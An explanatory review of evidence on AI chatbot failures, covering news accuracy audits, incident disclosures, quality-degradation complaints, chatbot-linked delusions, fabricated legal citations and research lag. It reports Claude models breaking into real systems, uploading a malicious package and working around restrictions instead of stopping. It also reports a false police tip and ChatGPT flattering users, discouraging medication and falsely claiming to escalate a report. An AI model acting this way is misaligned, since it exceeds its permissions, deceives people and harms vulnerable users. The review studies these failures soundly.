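Public broadcasters ran the largest outside test of consumer products for fabrication. The European Broadcasting Union produced the report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

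They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Many people have quoted this as the share of answers that are wrong, but the most common problem was sourcing:

| Significant problem | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Any | 45% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotes | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |

The 20% figure is an upper limit on fabrication because it also includes outdated information, as the EBU (2025) notes in its press release. For example, an assistant asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake could give a figure that had been correct a week earlier. In another case, Gemini presented a joke from a real Radio France comedy segment as fact, which was a failure to recognise satire rather than a fabrication.

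Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants combined. The broadcasters had made sourcing harder by asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

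The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they want AI companies to give more attention to their content and regulators to step in. But they also reported evidence of improvement. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The assistants also refused 0.5% of questions, down from 3%, so the improvement didn't come from declining to answer.

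All of these findings describe products from mid-2025. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the 45% figure in July 2026, by which time 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news. Newer tests measure different things. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, sometimes lending credibility to conspiracy theories. These results suggest that plain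 factual errors may be becoming less of a problem, but they can't show how far the 45% figure has fallen without a repeat of the broadcasters' test.

Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations does not establish how often chatbots invent things in everyday use, although outright fabrication was rare among the ways in which Claude distorted users' beliefs. A model that reads a transcript cannot recognise an invented reference without checking whether the reference exists, though it can spot flattery from the text alone. The study was also designed to find conversations that might mislead people about their lives, so it would probably not have counted a wrong date in a history essay.

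### Incident reports

Companies sometimes disclose individual failures instead of rates. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

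A second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations.

These reports establish that the events happened, but not how often they happen. Four break-ins could have occurred in a hundred test runs with a faulty connection or in a hundred thousand, and the models' behaviour would be far more worrying if there were only a hundred. The incidents also took place in tests and internal work, where models may be allowed to do things that a customer's chatbot can't.

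The number of known incidents also depends on how closely a company monitors its models. In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. It took two months for anyone to detect and report it. A company that monitors closely will find more such cases than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result.

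## User complaints, case reports and lawsuits

Users often notice a failure before the company does, but a complaint usually describes only one person's conversations and that person's guess at the cause. Investigators later confirmed some well-known complaints and found that others rested on a misleading test. Many remain unresolved because nobody can reproduce what the user saw. Resolving a complaint usually depends on having a record to check it against, such as a server log, a chat transcript or a law report.

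### Claims that a model has secretly got worse

Users regularly accuse AI companies of quietly weakening their models, and a July 2023 study seemed to confirm this for GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the model's March and June versions. The March version correctly answered whether a number was prime for 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version did so for 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

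Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Without checking any number, a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on this list, and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%. Both would score 50% on a list that was half primes. The programming test had a similar flaw. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running as written, and the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

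GPT-4 had certainly changed, which matters to a business whose software runs the model's output directly. But the tests measured the model's typical behavior more than its ability, so they neither proved nor ruled out the claimed decline.

Anthropic's users had a stronger case two years later. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, confirms that some of Claude's answers had got worse in August and early September. It blames three faults in the systems that run the models:

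- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, so an English answer could contain a Thai word.
- Another change in late August exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects it for two other models.

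Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones until late in the month. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes by 12 September.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and their success rate fell from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by 0.24 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift the score by about 2 points. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users fared much worse than average and could have been right to complain even though others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,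 had at least one message misrouted.

Much the same happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. On 26 March it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for an hour, kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

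Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. None of them affected the API, so an outsider who ran a benchmark through it would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not the cause.

Neither episode confirms the explanation many users prefer, that companies secretly degrade their models to save money. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and outsiders can't check. The lower reasoning setting comes closest, since the company deliberately gave up some quality for speed, but it announced the change inside the product and users could reverse it.

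Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the 2026 faults. Engineers can match a complaint to a particular change if it gives the date, product, model version and prompt, but a vague complaint that the model seems worse this week is of little use to them.

*A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) describes 22 patterns of error from more than 660 hours of work with Claude Opus 4.6. One is a gradual loss of instructions that the user gave earlier in a project. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one person using one model, without a comparison, and the number of hours doesn't make up for that. Beyer also often asked Claude what kind of mistake it had just made, although the paper warns that a model's account of its own mistakes is almost always a rationalisation. The patterns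 are good candidates for a controlled test, but they remain unconfirmed until someone runs one.

### Chatbots and delusions

Doctors and journalists have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which isn't an established diagnosis. The most useful reports include the chat log, because readers can then see what the chatbot wrote instead of relying on the patient's memory.

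*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who arrived at a hospital after a week of grandiose beliefs and about five hours' sleep in six nights. GPT-4o had told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

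The patient had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at the start of the week, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. His refusal of treatment is better evidence that the chatbot had an effect, because he gave it as a reason at the time. But he refused the same drug again weeks later, after his care plan had ruled out using ChatGPT.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a second patient, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had no history of psychosis, but she had depression, took a prescription stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without sleep. GPT-4o warned her that it couldn't replace her brother, but later told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She entered a psychiatric hospital hours later. Her illness later returned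 under different conditions.

The delusions came back three months later. By then her ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the relapse arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. This weakens the case that the chatbot caused her illness but doesn't refute it, because she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again. The doctors conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped form her first delusions.

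The order of events matters too. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis, so the chatbot can't have started it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who began messaging a chatbot three months before she became ill and sent it thousands of messages. Some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. This order is consistent with the chatbot contributing to her illness, but she also had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a virus, and was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Heavy use can also be an early symptom of mania, because a person becoming manic may stay up all night typing.

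A transcript can settle narrower claims about what a chatbot said. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over several weeks, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks tried to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT assured him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler found that this was false, so the log contains a fabrication as well as flattery. When Adler checked the transcript with OpenAI's own safety tools, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

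With enough users, such cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a first psychotic illness each year, which is close to the usual estimates, a product with 1.2 billion weekly users would have about 300,000 new cases among its users every year. Many of these people would have recent chats full of strange ideas. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review published in August 2026, concludes that the existing evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

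### Searching medical records

Two hospital systems have tried to count cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched an American medical centre's notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They then read the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have made their psychosis worse. That is 0.013% of 215,712 patients.

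The paper says those 215,712 people were everyone receiving mental health care, but its discussion describes 0.013% as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis. If, for example, 5% of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group rather than 0.013%.

Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, although 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers classed 18 as cases in which the chatbot amplified existing symptoms and only 3 as new illness in previously healthy people. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. That timing fits the model's reputation for flattery, but it also fits the growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish a cause.

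According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish team found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, or about 0.07%. That rate is five times the American one, partly because the Danish count also includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The researchers expect that they missed many cases, since a case counts only if a patient mentions the chatbot and somebody writes it down.

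Fortune (2026) reports that the Danish team found "only" 32 cases in which a chatbot eased loneliness, which is nearly as many as the 38 harmful cases. These counts are weak evidence about the balance of good and harm, because doctors' notes are mostly about problems.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that their rate "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance means little because OpenAI counts users who show such signs in a given week, whatever the cause, while the hospital's count covers more than three years and includes only patients whose doctors had linked their worsening to a chatbot. No study here estimates how often chatbots cause psychotic episodes. That would require following chatbot users and similar people who use chatbots less or not at all, and comparing how many in each group become ill.

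### Simulated patients

By simulating the user, researchers can test the chatbot's side of these conversations without putting anyone at risk. 404 Media describes a simulation by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who believes reality is a computer simulation. Psychiatrists who had treated such patients advised on the design. Five models received the same opening messages but behaved very differently. The safer ones grew more cautious as the conversation went on. Bergson and colleagues cite simulation research in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion.

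A smaller test, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), had more worrying results. It used simulated users and mostly one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. When told to be honest, the model objected clearly to the delusion, but within a few turns it was affirming it again. The model correctly criticised the same claims when they were presented on their own, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of knowledge.

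Luthra suspects that the model follows the pattern of its own earlier replies, but hasn't tested this. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that in long calculations, a model's earlier mistakes led to more mistakes.

These simulations confirm that some models affirm delusions over many turns, as the case reports describe. They also suggest that the behavior varies by model and that developers can reduce it. They can't show how the replies affect real people, because the users are simulated.

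### What a lawsuit adds

People who blame ChatGPT for such episodes have also sued OpenAI. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues note that seven suits filed in November 2025 accused the company of causing psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped with suicide or violence. By then more than a dozen private suits were under way.

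OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. This reply describes its safeguards in general terms and doesn't establish how an earlier version of ChatGPT affected a particular person.

All of these claims are allegations. The plaintiff's lawyers write the complaint and naturally quote the worst parts of a chat log. If the company asks a US judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes for the moment that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the company would then have broken the law. Letting a case go ahead therefore doesn't mean that the judge believed the plaintiff.

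Lawsuits become much more useful as evidence at the next stage, discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Plaintiffs could obtain records that no outside researcher has seen, such as staff warnings, the full results of user trials or the error rates of OpenAI's distress classifier. The public may still see few of these records, because courts can seal documents and many cases settle.

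Private plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. A chat log can show that the chatbot flattered someone or invited another message, but not why the company built it that way. Internal documents could show the reason, for example if they recorded that managers chose one version over another because people kept talking to it for longer. OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but this is a defendant's claim and, like the plaintiffs' allegation, not a finding.

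A verdict would also not establish how many other users a chatbot has harmed, because a civil court decides only whether the defendant more likely than not harmed this plaintiff. In US law, making an existing illness worse can be enough, so a plaintiff with a long psychiatric history could win.

### Invented citations in court

Fabricated legal citations are much easier to confirm. A judge or an opposing lawyer looks up the case, and either it exists or it doesn't. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such incidents. It has grown quickly:

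| Date | Cases listed | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The first count comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. The latest comes from Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States.

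Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and excludes mere accusations of this. It makes some exceptions for cases in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. A chatbot's role is therefore sometimes inferred, even though the citation is usually known to be fake. The list also covers other faults, such as false quotations and out-of-date advice.

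These decisions also document harm. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Linda Kevins, a New York judge who ruled in January that such errors waste the time and money of both the other side and the court. She added that they may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

Even 2,184 well-checked cases don't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how many court filings involved AI. The list would include about one in 90 of those filings if there were 200,000, and about one in 900 if there were 2 million. It also omits fake citations that nobody noticed, fakes that a lawyer removed before filing, and rulings that nobody sent to the database, which relies partly on public submissions. The seventeenfold growth doesn't show that models invent more citations than before, because more people now use AI for legal work and more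 judges know to check.

Hallucination rates have to come from tests. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, even though these tools search real legal documents before answering. That range is not an estimate of the share of court filings that contain a fake case, because the researchers wrote the queries and counted an answer as hallucinated if it either invented a case or misdescribed a real one.

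### Viral puzzles

Social media users like to share simple puzzles that chatbots get wrong. In 2024 the favourite was to ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Several leading models answered two instead of three. Readers could easily check the error, but the screenshots were a poor guide to how often it occurred, because people who got the right answer had little reason to post it.

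Popularity also makes a puzzle a poor test. Once millions of people have discussed it, the answer is likely to enter the training data of later models, and developers may fix the problem directly. For example, in its published instructions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, Anthropic told the model to count letters step by step. Someone who repeats the original puzzle a few months later and gets the right answer can't tell whether the model has learned to count letters or has only learned the answer for "strawberry". The original screenshot may have been genuine even if the model now answers correctly.

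Testing new words can separate these possibilities. *Why Do Large Language Models Struggle to Count Letters?* (Tairan Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested many words on a range of models. The models could generally recognise which letters a word contained but often miscounted them. Errors were most common in words with several repeated letters, and how common the word was made little difference. So the joke reflected a real and fairly general weakness in the models of 2024, and the systematic test showed when it occurred, which screenshots had not. Kelly and colleagues later applied the same idea to newer models by turning individual failures into families of related questions.

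## How well the published research describes current models

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish studies of them. For example, the letter-counting study tested models from 2024, so it can't show whether a chatbot released in late 2026 still miscounts. In 2026 several researchers measured how common this problem is by examining hundreds or thousands of papers.

### How far the tested models are behind

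In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly work for records from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 papers that test a named model in a field such as medicine, law or programming. They measured how far the best model in each paper was behind the best one available at the time of testing.

The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 is set at 150 by definition, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The highest score among available models rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so a gap in points can be converted into months of progress. The 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), for instance, is equivalent to about eight months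 at that rate.

The median gap was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress. This figure depends heavily on a guess, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, roughly the median time from submission to publication. That leaves no time to analyse the results and write the paper before submission, so the real gap is probably smaller. If the tests took place a year before publication, the median gap would be 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score, it was 3.52 points, or just over three months of progress. But researchers who record dates carefully may also choose newer models.

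Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model counted as GPT-3.5 or older, mostly because researchers wrote only "ChatGPT". Matching that name to the version available at the time lowers the overall median to about 9 points.

The evidence that the gap grew is stronger than the evidence for its size. The gap widened by 4.07 points per year of publication, and it grew under every assumption about dates that the researchers tried and on two other capability scales. The tested models also improved, but at about two-thirds the pace of the best ones.

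An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" in general, and the share is rising. The estimate includes conclusions based on a dozen leading models as well as those based on a single cheap one. Among 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% state whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. That setting can affect results a lot, as the tests with reworded maths problems showed.

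All this is a reason for caution when a paper concludes that AI can't do something, but as Gringras and Salahshoor point out, it doesn't show that the paper is wrong. They didn't rerun any tests, and a newer model may fail in the same way. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions test older models than papers with positive ones, so critics don't seem to be picking weak models to make a point.

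### Where the delay comes from

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measures how old models are when research on them is published. It covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compare models with each other or with some standard. (A preprint and its journal version can count as two.) The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Among the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor model, 97% appeared after that successor's release.

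Peer review explains only part of the delay. In the 545 articles with usable dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the article appeared a median of 137 days later. For 80.6% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes one paper, from a hand-picked set of 40, whose newest model was about 287 days old even though the journal published the paper three days after accepting it.

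In medicine, the most rigorous studies tend to test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Half of the trials that named a model didn't describe it precisely enough to identify the version.

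Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the trials used a "discontinued" model family, meaning one that gets no new releases, while trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies. This evidence is weak because it includes only 22 trials of families still in development, and the longer a trial takes, the more likely its model is to be discontinued by the end. A family that keeps getting new versions also counts as young, even if the trial used an early version. Slow trials may still be a large part of the problem.

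| Study | Measure | Typical value | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Points behind the best model at testing | Median 10.45 | Up 4.07 a year |
| Gabashvili | Days from the model's release to publication | Median 474 | Median 246 in 2023, 531 in 2026 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Months from the model's release to publication | Mean about 18 in mid-2026 | Mean about 4 in early 2023 |

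All three studies find that papers typically test outdated models and that the lag has grown since 2023. ChatGPT was only months old in 2023, so some of that growth was unavoidable. The age of tested models may also have stopped rising. Gabashvili's median age fell slightly, from 557 days in 2025 to 531 in 2026, although the share of publications whose models had been overtaken by a successor kept growing.

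The three studies probably share many medical papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. About 77% of the publications in Gabashvili's study concern health, as do about a third of those in *Frontier Lag*. The studies may describe research on jailbreaks or sycophancy less well, because much of it appears first as preprints, which tend to test newer models. Still, some of the best-known work in these areas used older models. The *Science* experiments on flattery used GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when they appeared.

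### What researchers choose to study

The number of papers about a failure is a poor guide to how often it happens. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLLMs*, used a language model to find 14,648 papers on the limitations of such models, from January 2022 to March 2025, and sorted them by topic. At the main language-processing conferences, reasoning got the most attention, with 8.9% of all papers on language models in 2024. Contamination got the least, with 0.9%. The failure modes covered here correspond only roughly to the survey's topics:

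| Failure mode | Nearest topic | Conference papers, 2024 | Preprints, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | Hallucination | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Brittle guardrails | Security risks | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Inconsistency | Prompt sensitivity | No separate topic | 1.8% |
| Contamination | Data contamination | 0.9% | No separate topic |
| Sycophancy | None | – | – |
| Engagement-seeking | None | – | – |

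Kostikova and colleagues warn that the share of papers discussing a problem reflects researchers' attention rather than the problem's severity. Among preprints on language models, the share that discussed hallucination rose from 1.3% in 2022 to 4.1% in 2023. ChatGPT had made the problem familiar to millions of people, but models hadn't become three times as likely to invent facts.

The survey's lack of topics for sycophancy and engagement-seeking doesn't mean that they are rare or unstudied. Some papers on them may be filed under "alignment limitations". The survey also ends a month before the GPT-4o update that drew wide press attention to flattery, and the later review by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues found 70 papers on sycophancy.

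The way researchers look for failures also affects what they find. According to Song and colleagues, researchers studying reasoning failures typically start with a simple test that reveals a glaring mistake, then run larger evaluations to see how general it is. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but it concentrates the tests where somebody has already seen a model fail, so adding up the results can't give a failure rate for reasoning in general.

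Surveys also lag behind current models because they cover earlier studies. Song and colleagues' survey appeared in 2026, but when they discuss whether models understand other people's beliefs, they treat GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, as the newer models. They report that these models pass many standard tests that GPT-3 failed, but still make mistakes when the task is changed slightly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar lag in medicine, where reviews discussed models about ten months older than those in ordinary studies.

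### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Even a test of the newest model is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for Bean and colleagues and found that 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they are supposed to measure, but only about 41% have a widely accepted definition.

Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offer evidence that their test measures what it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% compare the models with people. Few report how uncertain their results are, so some published rankings may reflect little more than chance. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

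The choice of questions can make a score misleading even when the definition is clear. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Weak benchmarks also affect the measured research lag, because the Epoch index combines benchmark scores. If developers tune their newest models to those benchmarks, or if leaked answers raise the scores as in the SWE-bench audits, the best models will seem further ahead than they are. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

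### What developers can leave out

Developers can test a model before anyone else has it, so their results are usually the most current. But they decide which results to publish, and they have an obvious reason to prefer favourable ones. For example, OpenAI reported large improvements in ChatGPT's replies to people in distress without giving the starting rate in real use. Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index (cited by Gringras and Salahshoor).

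Outsiders often can't repeat an older test, because companies withdraw models or change what runs under the same name. Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out that a trial of "ChatGPT" is impossible to replicate if it gives neither a version nor a date. Only 7 of the 40 papers in Iacono's set gave a dated version or something equally precise. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that academics who can't afford access may keep testing older free models, which would leave most research on the best models to a few rich laboratories with ties to the industry.

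Companies also hold most of the data on how people use chatbots, so outsiders can rarely measure how common a failure is. None of these studies counted the unfavourable results that developers withheld, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Where newer models have improved, outdated academic tests make a failure look more common than it is now, while selective company reports make it look rarer. These biases can't be assumed to cancel out, because they often affect different failures. For example, outsiders regularly test the factual accuracy of new models, but the published rates of distress among ChatGPT users come only from OpenAI.

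### Which findings last

An old result remains evidence about the model tested. If GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024, that will always be true, but "language models score 68%" may be false within months. Iacono therefore suggests judging the age of each claim separately rather than that of the whole paper, and proposes a rough order in which claims go out of date. Nobody has validated this order, but it fits much of the evidence on these failures.

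Scores, rankings and refusal rates change fastest. The best net score on AA-Omniscience, for example, rose from just above 0 to 67 in about a year.

Error patterns are less predictable. Models that reason before each answer no longer compound their own mistakes in long calculations, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at questioning users' assumptions.

A finding about why a failure happens can apply to newer models as long as the conditions behind it hold. For example, scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" will reward guessing in any model, however capable, until developers change the scoring. But researchers have to measure how much each new version of a model guesses.

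Findings about effects on people also often stay relevant longer, because people change more slowly than software. In the live-chat experiment on flattery, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take, so the result mostly concerns how people respond to being told they are right. A newer model that gave the same verdict would probably have a similar effect, although it might give that verdict less often.

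The laboratory trial with biology novices is an exception. Its result could already be out of date, because the effect it measured also depends on how good the model's advice is.
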